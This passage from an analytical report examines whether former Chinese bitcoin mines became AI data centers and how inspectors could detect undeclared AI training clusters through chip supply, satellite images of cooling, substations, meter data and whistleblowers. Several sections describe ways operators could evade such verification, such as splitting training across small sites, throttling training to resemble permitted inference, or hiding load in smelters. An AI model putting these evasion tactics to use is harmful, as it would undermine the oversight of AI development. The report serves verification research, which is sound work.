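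Two large companies, BTC.top and Bitdeer, also had machines in Xinjiang. BTC.top told Forkast that the blackouts of April 2021 cut its output from 25 bitcoins a day to about 9.4. The lost output was about 1.7% of the world's daily total and would have taken roughly 200 MW to mine at the network's average efficiency. Bitdeer, which split off from the machine maker Bitmain, had machines outside the area that lost power. Nobody has publicly connected either company's Xinjiang sites to a later data center.

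Covert mining is the best-documented computing load in Xinjiang after the ban. Some covert mines may have reused sites from before 2021, but no public record matches their addresses to those of the earlier sites.

### Inner Mongolia

Bitmain's mine in Ordos was one of the most famous in the world. IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China* describes nine warehouses there, filled almost entirely with the company's own Antminer S9 machines. There is no comparable account of AI accelerators at the site after Inner Mongolia's April 2021 deadline for closing its mines, so the mining is documented but a conversion is not.

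According to CoinDesk, the 2020 list of 21 suspected mines included two Bitmain subsidiaries, a subsidiary of the mining-machine maker Ebang, and China Telecom's Inner Mongolia branch, based in Ordos. China Telecom also runs data centers at Horinger, so the same company is connected to both a suspected mine and data centers. But those data centers are in a different city and were already operating in 2018, two years before the list.

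The Ordos branch may have mined cryptocurrency for itself or rented space to miners. If it did so in an ordinary data center, that building would be much easier to use for AI than a fan-cooled mining shed. The site would meet the standard if it now holds AI accelerators, although the owner would be returning a data center to its intended use rather than rebuilding a mine. It is not publicly known what the building holds now.

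Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI, with planned investment of over 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

Evidence from individual sites suggests new construction. The Star describes workers leaving a cluster of building sites on the city's eastern edge, and Epoch AI's satellite images of the VNET campus show workers clearing land in 2024. This evidence doesn't cover all 84 projects, and a small one could occupy a former crypto mine. No one can yet document more than the arrival of AI centers in a region that once had crypto mines.

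Four more AI projects broke ground in Horinger in the autumn of 2026, according to *和林格尔新区四个智算项目集中开工 总投资152亿元* (高, 2026). Together they will cost about 15.2 billion yuan and provide 630,000 square meters of floor space on 47 hectares. At least two are meant for developing or training large models. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the developers are reusing buildings.

Baotou, an industrial city west of Hohhot, has a Big Data Industrial Park, but no published case links a crypto mine there to AI. In an investment catalogue, the city government (包头市人民政府, 2025) seeks partners for a data-trading and storage center near the park. The 50-million-yuan project would be located in a district government service hall, not a former mine.

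### Sichuan and Yunnan

China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) describes the 26 projects on Sichuan's list as "suspected" mines, which officials would close if they confirmed the suspicion. The list names companies, so an investigator could trace them, but if they found an AI center at a listed address, they would still need separate evidence that someone had mined there.

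The Heishui mine, in Aba (also called Ngawa) prefecture, is the best-documented site on the list. Caixin's reporters saw it running, watched it close, and photographed villagers loading the machines onto a truck two days later. The owner and the manager, identified by the pseudonyms Liu Weimin and Ye Lang, both planned to stay in mining. Neither mentioned AI, which was not an obvious business for them in July 2021. No later report describes AI computing on the site.

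An investor in one of the 26 projects told Feng and Borak that he was trying to move his mine to Russia. There is no published account of a conversion at the other projects, in the hydropower counties of Ganzi, Liangshan and Ya'an, or at the 246 stations in Yunnan that officials told to stop supplying miners.

Some of the dams may no longer be running. After the ban, Sichuan's water authorities reviewed 5,131 small hydropower stations and shut 1,360, about a quarter, according to Forkast's *Sichuan shuts 1,360 hydropower stations for suspected crypto-related checks*. The authorities gave no exact reason, so the connection with mining is a guess. A mine that depended on a private line from one of those stations would have lost its only power supply.

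| Site or area | Mining load | End of legal mining | Strongest documented link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhundong, Xinjiang | Up to 1.9 GW (industry figure for Xinjiang) | June 2021 | None |
| Bitmain mine, Ordos | Nine warehouses | April 2021 (regional deadline) | None |
| China Telecom branch, Ordos | Unknown | April 2021 (regional deadline) | Same company |
| Ulanqab | Unknown | April 2021 (regional deadline) | Same city, but on newly built sites where details are known |
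| Baotou | Unknown | April 2021 (regional deadline) | None |
| Heishui, Sichuan | Up to 240 MW | June 2021 | None |
| Other 25 projects on Sichuan's list | Unknown | June 2021 | None |
| 246 stations, Yunnan | 0.23 GW (official estimate) | By December 2021 | None |

### How much the lack of reports shows

A conversion on the scale of Heishui would be hard to miss if its owner ran it openly, because it would be expensive and local officials would want credit for it. If it cost as much per megawatt as Huawei's Horinger campus, the total would be about $6 billion, nearly as much as the campus itself.

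Officials publicize much smaller projects. In December 2026, a news site in Inner Mongolia ran an article about an AI center under construction in Erenhot, a town on the Mongolian border. The article, *算力上新！二连浩特拓远智算中心项目稳步推进* (张 and 于, 2026), gives the center's cost (320 million yuan), planned capacity (2,250 petaflops), construction schedule and likely customers. At Horinger's power use per chip, the center would draw only about 5 MW.

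But such articles rarely say what was on a site before. If that AI center occupied a former bitcoin mine, the local newspaper could have covered it just as fully without mentioning bitcoin. Neither the owner nor the officials who had once welcomed the miners would have had a reason to bring it up. If the mine had been registered as a data center, it might also have kept its name.

The lack of reports is good evidence against a large number of conversions only if each one was fairly likely to be reported. Suppose, as a guess, that each conversion independently had a one in ten chance of producing a report that identified the site as a former mine. Ten conversions would then all go unreported about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), but thirty would do so only about 4% of the time. If the chance were one in fifty, thirty conversions would all go unreported about 55% of the time.

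Land records, equipment tenders and the energy reviews that large projects must pass would be better evidence than news reports. They can give a plot number, a substation or a planned load that could be checked against the addresses of known mines. No one is known to have published such a comparison for the four provinces. Until someone does, the lack of documented conversions there does not show that none took place.

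The lack of public reports is almost no evidence against secret training clusters at former mining sites, since their owners would try to keep them out of the news. The costs of conversion are a better reason to doubt that many exist.

### What the miners did instead

Miners left Inner Mongolia first. Most of them moved to Sichuan in the spring of 2021, according to an industry source quoted by Fortune (2021). Sichuan closed its crypto mines weeks later.

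Bitmain built a mine in Texas in 2019, and Bit Digital began moving machines out of China in late 2020, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China* (2021). In May 2021 the Shenzhen company BIT Mining signed a $26 million deal for a mine in Texas, Caixin reported. The mining pool BTC.com asked a Hong Kong trade association to help it find sites in Canada and the United States, the association's co-chair told Forkast.

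The Heishui mine's owner could afford to move abroad. He sent teams to look for sites in North America and Kazakhstan, and in mid-June his company bought a Canadian oilfield that might fuel a crypto mine. He had also invested in health care, real estate and games. His manager, who had mortgaged an apartment to get into the business, planned to buy old machines and keep mining on a smaller scale, believing that the ban applied only to companies.

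A repair company in Shenzhen told Forkast that most of the mining equipment it handled was going abroad. Miners moving to North America wanted new, efficient models, while those going to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan preferred cheaper second-hand machines.

Miners who moved abroad often found conditions harder than they expected. In its account of the 2026 summit in Hong Kong, 算力之心 reports that after Chinese miners suddenly arrived in Kazakhstan, new rules disrupted the power prices they had agreed. In Ethiopia, rationing at one point cut the electricity supply to about 23%, and many machines sat idle.

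In the United States, Chinese-owned mines faced political risk. In May 2024, President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned mining company in Wyoming to sell its land within 120 days on national security grounds. *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming* (Rowe, 2024) reports that Chinese owners had mines in at least 12 states by then.

Canaan, the machine maker, has kept growing and now has 7.45 EH/s of its own mining capacity, which would draw about 95 MW even if every machine were its latest model. Poolin, once one of China's main mining pools, filed for bankruptcy protection, according to 吴说's (2026) review of mining news for July 2026. By then mining difficulty, which follows the world's hashrate, had fallen almost 20% from its peak, so even established miners had reason to look for another business.

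算力之心 reports that some miners who left China have turned their mines abroad into AI data centers, but it doesn't name the sites or give their capacity in megawatts. Others are trying cheaper ways to enter AI computing. Volcminer, which made desktop mining machines, is turning them into desktop AI devices and plans an inference chip.

Wei Zhenyu, the general manager of MaxBit Power, started mining in Xinjiang in 2018 and moved to Russia in 2021, where the company generates its own electricity from natural gas. Wei sees Russia as an open market for AI data centers and thinks a well-located one could pay for itself in about eight months. This estimate is optimistic, and Wei has power to sell. The main customers would be Chinese internet companies, which have not yet arrived.

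## Which signs would reveal an undeclared training cluster

The best signs of an undeclared training cluster at a former mining site are chip purchases and the construction of cooling systems. Electricity use is a weaker sign because a bitcoin mine draws power in much the same way. An inspector who knew only that a site in Xinjiang had an unexplained 100 MW load should suspect covert mining first.

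Bitcoin miners inevitably leave a trace. The blocks they find reveal the world's total hashrate, and pool operators can see roughly where miners connect from. Chinese telecom officials traced miners through this pool traffic, but AI training has no pools, and a developer can keep the finished model, a large file of numbers, without sending anything to anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, that the distinctive traffic of a training cluster passes between its accelerators and never leaves the site. The owner can bring in data and take out the model on hard drives.

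Inspectors' access also depends on who they work for. Foreign analysts can buy satellite images and estimate how many chips Huawei makes, but they can't read China's electricity meters. Chinese officials can do all three, so they have a much better chance of finding a cluster that a company or local government has hidden. If the central government were hiding the cluster, its records would not help foreigners find it.

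### Chip supply

Mining machines can't train AI models, so the owner of a former mine has to bring in every accelerator. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The campus has 170 MW of IT power, so at the same ratio a 100 MW cluster would need about 66,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 48,000 H100s.

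A cluster of 66,000 Ascend chips would take a noticeable share of China's supply, about 8% of Huawei's 2025 output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts that output at 805,000 chips, up from 507,000 in 2024. Large orders also tend to leak. The press reported DeepSeek's order for its Inner Mongolia data center while the site was still under construction. Nobody could equip a one-gigawatt site from existing stock, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. But a buyer who needed only 66,000 chips could spread the purchase over several companies and a year or two.

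*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers. At the time, more than 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI work, so inspectors who visited every large data center would mostly find ordinary servers. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so those factories would be much easier to monitor.

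Foreign inspectors would have trouble tracking chips in China. Most tracking proposals rely on a few companies outside the country, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory. But the Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's chips, and foreigners could not count them at the factory without an agreement. Without one, they have to rely on estimates, which are too rough to reveal 66,000 missing chips. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. A 10% error in that total would be 150,000 chips, enough for a cluster of more than 200 MW.

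The worldwide count of AI chips has a larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain untraced. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts each, a million chips would fill at least ten 100 MW sites. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has listed, so the figure is an upper limit on hidden computing rather than an estimate of it.

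Spending is another sign of an undeclared cluster. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 million per megawatt, a 100 MW cluster would cost $3.8 billion, about 30 times as much as a bitcoin mine of the same size. A bank, ministry or tax office that would overlook a mine might notice spending on that scale.

A former crypto mine offers some cover for the deliveries, because people nearby are used to trucks full of electronics. But the trucks would carry equipment that a crypto mine doesn't use. A 100 MW cluster of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, for example, would need about 2,700 racks and more than a million optical transceivers to connect the chips.

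### Cooling and construction in satellite images

An AI data center's cooling equipment usually has to stand outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A factory or warehouse can have any of these, but the combination is typical of an AI data center.

Epoch AI also uses the cooling equipment to estimate power. Analysts count the units, measure their fans and floor area, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

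IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google data center in Nebraska, an estimate based on seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, came to 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in the permit. That is about 30 MW per tower, so a 100 MW cluster would need only about four towers of that size.

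According to the product specifications, the true capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. In practice, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between about 70 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

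The Huawei campus at Horinger shows what analysts can see when they know where to look. Epoch AI followed it from the first land clearing:

| Date of image or event | What was visible | Epoch AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing in three zones after an official ceremony | Construction had started |
| February 24, 2025 | Buildings 1 and 4 structurally complete, but Building 4 still short of several cooling towers | Neither was operating yet |
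| June 11, 2025 | Colored artifacts on Building 1's cooling fans | Building 1 was operating (42 MW) |
| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1, a crane over Building 4 | Building 4 was not yet at full capacity |
| May 12, 2026 | Fan artifacts and parked cars at Building 4 | Building 4 was operating (87 MW in total) |
| August 18, 2026 | Fan artifacts at Building 5 | Building 5 was operating (170 MW in total) |

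The satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored artifacts in the image and a still fan doesn't. Such details matter because a building that looks finished may not be operating. Building 4 looked nearly finished almost 15 months before Epoch AI could conclude that it was operating.

Analysts can tell little from the buildings alone. Horinger's northern zone has almost the same three-story buildings as the other two zones but far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye think it probably holds no powerful AI chips. They estimate that the four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects only 216 MW for the same four buildings because it multiplies their capacity by the share of racks in use in the Horinger area, about 76%. That share came from a published report, and the types of chips came from Huawei's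 sales. Even with this information, Cottier and Bye's 90% range for the computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts studying an undeclared site would have little evidence beyond the cooling equipment.

Analysts would also have to find an undeclared cluster first, whereas Huawei announced Horinger publicly with a ceremony. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown sites. Smaller data centers can occupy existing buildings that look like any other. A list of former mining sites would help a great deal, since analysts could compare old and new images of each one instead of searching all of Xinjiang.

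An owner who reused a crypto mine's building could avoid the most visible stage of construction. At Horinger, 16 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first image of a finished AI building, but a converted mine might show no land clearing or new building. Chillers or cooling towers would still have to replace the mine's fans, and a new row of diesel generators would be an even better clue that the owner had stopped mining.

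These clues are weaker at two kinds of site. Some recent mines pipe liquid to their machines and already have large cooling units outdoors. A half-empty data center that once rented space to miners may have had chillers, generators and a substation from the start. If its cooling is powerful enough, the owner could replace mining machines with accelerators without changing anything a satellite can see.

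Larger clusters are also easier to spot. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images recognized every one above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample was small, and nobody was trying to hide the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips need about twice as much power for the same work, so a cluster using them would reach 10 MW with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

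Heat-sensing satellites may help show whether a site is running. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 meters across. But 100 MW of mining machines give off as much heat as 100 MW of accelerators, so a thermal image can't show which is inside.

Public data on China's AI data centers is thin. Epoch AI estimates that its database contained 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites worldwide in September. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counts more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. Even if all 86 sites had been Chinese, the database would have covered only about a third of that list, which includes only announced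 projects.

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs for very large AI data centers. They found that only the VNET campus in Ulanqab and a Huawei campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in size. This makes it less likely that a hub contains an overlooked campus of that size, but most of the miners were outside the hubs.

### Substations and power lines

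A new data center in an empty field needs a new substation, which can be a useful early sign, but a former crypto mine already has one. Substations in the United States are usually open yards full of equipment, while those in China are often inside plain rectangular buildings with only the cables visible.

The old substation limits the cluster's size, and an inspector could estimate that limit by comparing the substation in satellite images with one of known capacity. At Colossus, an AI data center in Tennessee, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. An analyst could infer from satellite images that another of about the same size would supply a similar amount, and the utility later announced an additional 150 MW. If a mine's substation can deliver 200 MW, it can support about 133 MW of AI computing at the ratio the American company Galaxy achieved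 at its converted mine. A larger cluster would need visible new equipment.

An operator can't hide much training at a site on a private line from a small dam, because training through the winter, when the river runs low, would require a visible new grid connection or power plant.

The limits are looser in Xinjiang's coal districts, where a plant that supplies an industrial park directly may have hundreds of megawatts to spare and would need no new line to the public grid. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of powering small clusters with naval reactors, which can each generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts. That seems unlikely when a developer can buy coal power cheaply.

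### Provincial electricity statistics

Monthly statistics are useless for finding a single cluster. A 200 MW load running all month uses:

200 MW × 730 hours = 146,000 MWh, or 146 GWh

The average mining province used about 23,400 GWh a month before the ban, so the cluster would add about 0.6% to that. George and colleagues could barely detect the 5% fall that followed the ban, with a standard error of 669 GWh per province.

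Suppose each of the four mining provinces secretly gained one 200 MW cluster, and researchers tested for a change with the same precision. The true effect of 146 GWh a month would be only 0.22 standard errors. The researchers would get a statistically significant result about 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance if there were no clusters, so the test would be almost useless for detecting them. The estimated change would have to be about 1,310 GWh a month, or 1.8 GW in every province, to reach significance. If only one province had a cluster, the average would change by only 37 GWh a month.

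Ordinary growth creates the same problem. Yunnan's electricity use rose by an average of 2.5 GW in the year to the first half of 2026. A 200 MW cluster would add as much as the province normally adds in a month.

A cluster at any site would be too small to notice in these totals, so using a former mining site would not hide it better. Statistics for a county or a single industrial park would be more revealing. In a park that uses 1,000 MW, the same 200 MW cluster would increase power use by 20%.

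### Meter data

A meter at the site measures the cluster's load directly, so demand from millions of other customers can't mask it. The utility would see 100 MW of steady demand and the owner would need to explain it, but many explanations are possible.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that power monitoring can find a 10 MW load but can't identify it as AI. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration counted 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. At a former mining site, the most obvious explanation for such a load is that mining has resumed.

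More detailed power readings might distinguish a training cluster from a mine, because a cluster's load can jump within milliseconds and a mine's doesn't. Ordinary billing meters are far too slow to record these jumps, and batteries at the site could smooth them out. The owner's decisions over several months about when to run the site may be more informative. A miner has reason to switch off when the price of Bitcoin falls or power becomes expensive. The owner of an AI cluster would keep it running because the chips are too expensive to leave idle, though a miner with very cheap power might keep running too.

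Outsiders can get meter data only if the utility cooperates, and the main utilities in China belong to the state. Meter data would therefore help Beijing find a cluster that a province had hidden, but would rarely help foreigners. An owner can also avoid the utility by generating power on site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power measurements to check data centers that a country has already declared. Sensors inside them would show roughly how much computing the chips had done. Inspectors would compare this with the work the operator reported and rerun parts of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the reported work explained only 70% of the computing, for example, the rest might be an undeclared training run. This method can't find a data center that nobody has declared, and it depends on sensors and techniques that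 still need years of development.

Scher and Thiergart warn that operators could evade a simpler test. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering requests, which is permitted, uses 20%. An operator could slow a training run to 20% so that it looked like permitted work. Training would take twice as long, but a government determined to break an agreement might accept the delay.

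Inspectors may also know about a data center but not who is using it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. An owner who wanted to hide a training run could rent space in a known data center and leave the old mine empty.

### People who know about the site

Whistleblowers who have been inside a building could settle at once whether it houses an undeclared training cluster. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways of verifying an agreement, but treat satellite images only as a supplement. One reason is that people could reveal a project even if its owner divided it among many small sites. These methods also need little new technology, but nobody can predict whether someone will talk.

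The chance depends on how many people know. If each of them independently has a probability *p* of telling an inspector, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^number of people

The mine at Heishui in Sichuan had 80 workers, and a large AI conversion in Texas expected about 300. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one leak would be 55% with 80 people and 95% with 300. If fear of punishment reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance with 300 people would fall to 26%, but a gigawatt project with 3,000 construction workers would still have a 95% chance. These calculations assume that people act independently and are all equally likely to leak. In reality people influence one another, and most construction workers would not know what the building was for, so the true chances could be much lower.

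Converting an old crypto mine takes fewer builders than building a new site, and the owner can plausibly tell them that it is a mine or an ordinary data center. Hiring network engineers and liquid-cooling specialists is harder to hide, because few of them live near the old mines.

| Sign | What a former mining site hides | What it can't hide | Can the sign distinguish AI from mining? |
|---|---|---|---|
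| Chip supply | Truckloads of electronics | The purchase of tens of thousands of accelerators | Yes |
| Cooling and construction | Land clearing, perhaps the building itself | New chillers, cooling towers and generators | Usually, but not at a liquid-cooled mine or a data center |
| Grid equipment | The need for a new connection | The maximum load, and any upgrade | Rarely |
| Provincial statistics | No more than any other site | A change of several gigawatts | No |
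| Meter data | The reason for heavy, steady use | The size and timing of the load | Rarely |
| Human sources | The purpose of the building work | The machines, from anyone who goes inside | Yes |

### How large a cluster someone could hide

Gigawatt sites are hard to keep secret, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Their cooling systems are easy to recognize from space, and thousands of people from many organizations help build the sites. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb program, are misleading.

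Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued the opposite on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He said that if China's leader became convinced that larger training runs were decisive, the leader could gather the country's chips in one place and hide them in a factory that already draws power to make steel.

Patel is right that heavy industry could hide the electricity. An aluminum smelter in Yunnan that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws almost 800 MW, far more than any known bitcoin mine in China did. Its grid connection would need little change, and the utility would see the same steady load. But if the owner diverted 100 MW to AI chips, the smelter would make about 63,000 fewer tonnes of aluminum a year. Inspectors could notice the shortfall by comparing the electricity bill with shipments of metal.

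The factory would not hide the cooling nearly as well. A gigawatt of computing would need more than 30 towers as large as those at Google's site in Nebraska. Steelworks already have cooling towers, so a few more might not attract attention, but dozens of new ones would show up in a comparison of old and new images. The factory also would not hide the purchase of several hundred thousand chips. Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger for a gigawatt cluster, and Patel's for a 100 MW one.

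Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner actively conceals them. All but the largest former mines in China would fall within or below that range.

An owner could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 in total. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government could probably hide clusters of that size and might accept a cost increase of, say, 30% for secrecy. Inner Mongolia closed more than 40 mines, and the average one could have powered Huawei chips equivalent to about 5,400 H100s.

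Training across so many sites would require fast data links between them, which old mines don't have. New fiber cables to 20 remote industrial sites would themselves be a clue. Huawei's less efficient chips would also raise each site's load to more than 10 MW, enough for the satellite test to detect. Epoch AI doesn't expect developers to need to train across multiple sites soon, because single data centers are growing fast enough. Only an owner who cared a lot about secrecy would have a reason to do it.

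Hiding a cluster will become easier as chips and training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third. If chips kept improving at that rate for three years, a cluster that needs 100 MW today would need about 25 MW. Better training methods would reduce the figure further.

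### An unexplained 100 MW load in Xinjiang

Suppose a Chinese official finds a site in Xinjiang that draws 100 MW and has no registered user. It could be a covert crypto mine, an undeclared AI cluster, or something else, such as a chemical plant or an ordinary data center with faulty paperwork. The official can compare these possibilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The official starts with the expected number of sites of each kind. For each new piece of evidence, the official multiplies each number by the chance of seeing that evidence at that kind of site.

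All the starting numbers here are illustrative guesses. Suppose Xinjiang has 600 MW of covert mining, half of it at sites of about 100 MW. That makes three sites. Suppose there are two other unexplained industrial loads of that size, and a 5% chance that the region has one undeclared AI cluster, which counts as 0.05 sites. The probability that the load is an AI cluster is then:

0.05 ÷ (3 + 0.05 + 2) ≈ 1%

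The figure for AI is low as much because of the owners' motives as because of the cost. China bans mining but subsidizes AI computing, so miners have to hide from officials, while most AI developers would rather attract their attention. An AI owner might still want secrecy, for example to conceal chips obtained in violation of US export controls, but would need billions of dollars and many scarce chips, while a miner can fill a site with cheap old machines.

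Each row of the table adds one piece of evidence. The chances are guesses too, and each applies only if the official has already found the evidence in the rows above.

| Evidence added | Chance at a mine | Chance at an AI cluster | Chance at another site | Probability of a mine | Probability of an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 59% | 1% |
| Steady load, day and night | 90% | 90% | 50% | 72% | 1% |
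| New chillers or cooling towers | 10% | 90% | 20% | 53% | 8% |
| New rows of backup generators | 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% | 27% |
| A traced delivery of thousands of accelerators | 0.1% | 20% | 0.2% | under 1% | 98% |

The steady power load mainly makes other industries less likely. It hardly helps distinguish AI clusters from mines, because both produce it. New cooling and generators make AI much more likely, but an ordinary data center would have them too. Only the accelerators make AI by far the most likely explanation.

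Different starting guesses don't change the first conclusion. If the starting probability of an AI cluster were ten times as high, its probability given the steady load would still be only 11%, compared with 65% for a mine. If Xinjiang had only one covert mine of this size, a mine would still be 20 times as likely as an AI cluster.

Other evidence would point toward mining. If the official knew only that the load was steady, and satellite images then showed no new cooling, the probability of AI would fall to about 0.1%, assuming 10% of AI clusters could run without new cooling. Traffic to a mining pool would make a mine almost certain. So would a sudden shutdown when inspectors began looking for miners, as happened in Xinjiang in December 2025. Tracking the world's hashrate would not help, because 100 MW of mining machines add only about 5 EH/s, less than 0.5% of the network.

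If the site in this example had new cooling and generators but the official had no record of the chips, the chance that it was an AI cluster would be about one in four, high enough to justify a visit. A mining machine needs one thin network cable, while a rack of accelerators has hundreds of optical fibers, so the official could tell them apart within a few minutes inside.
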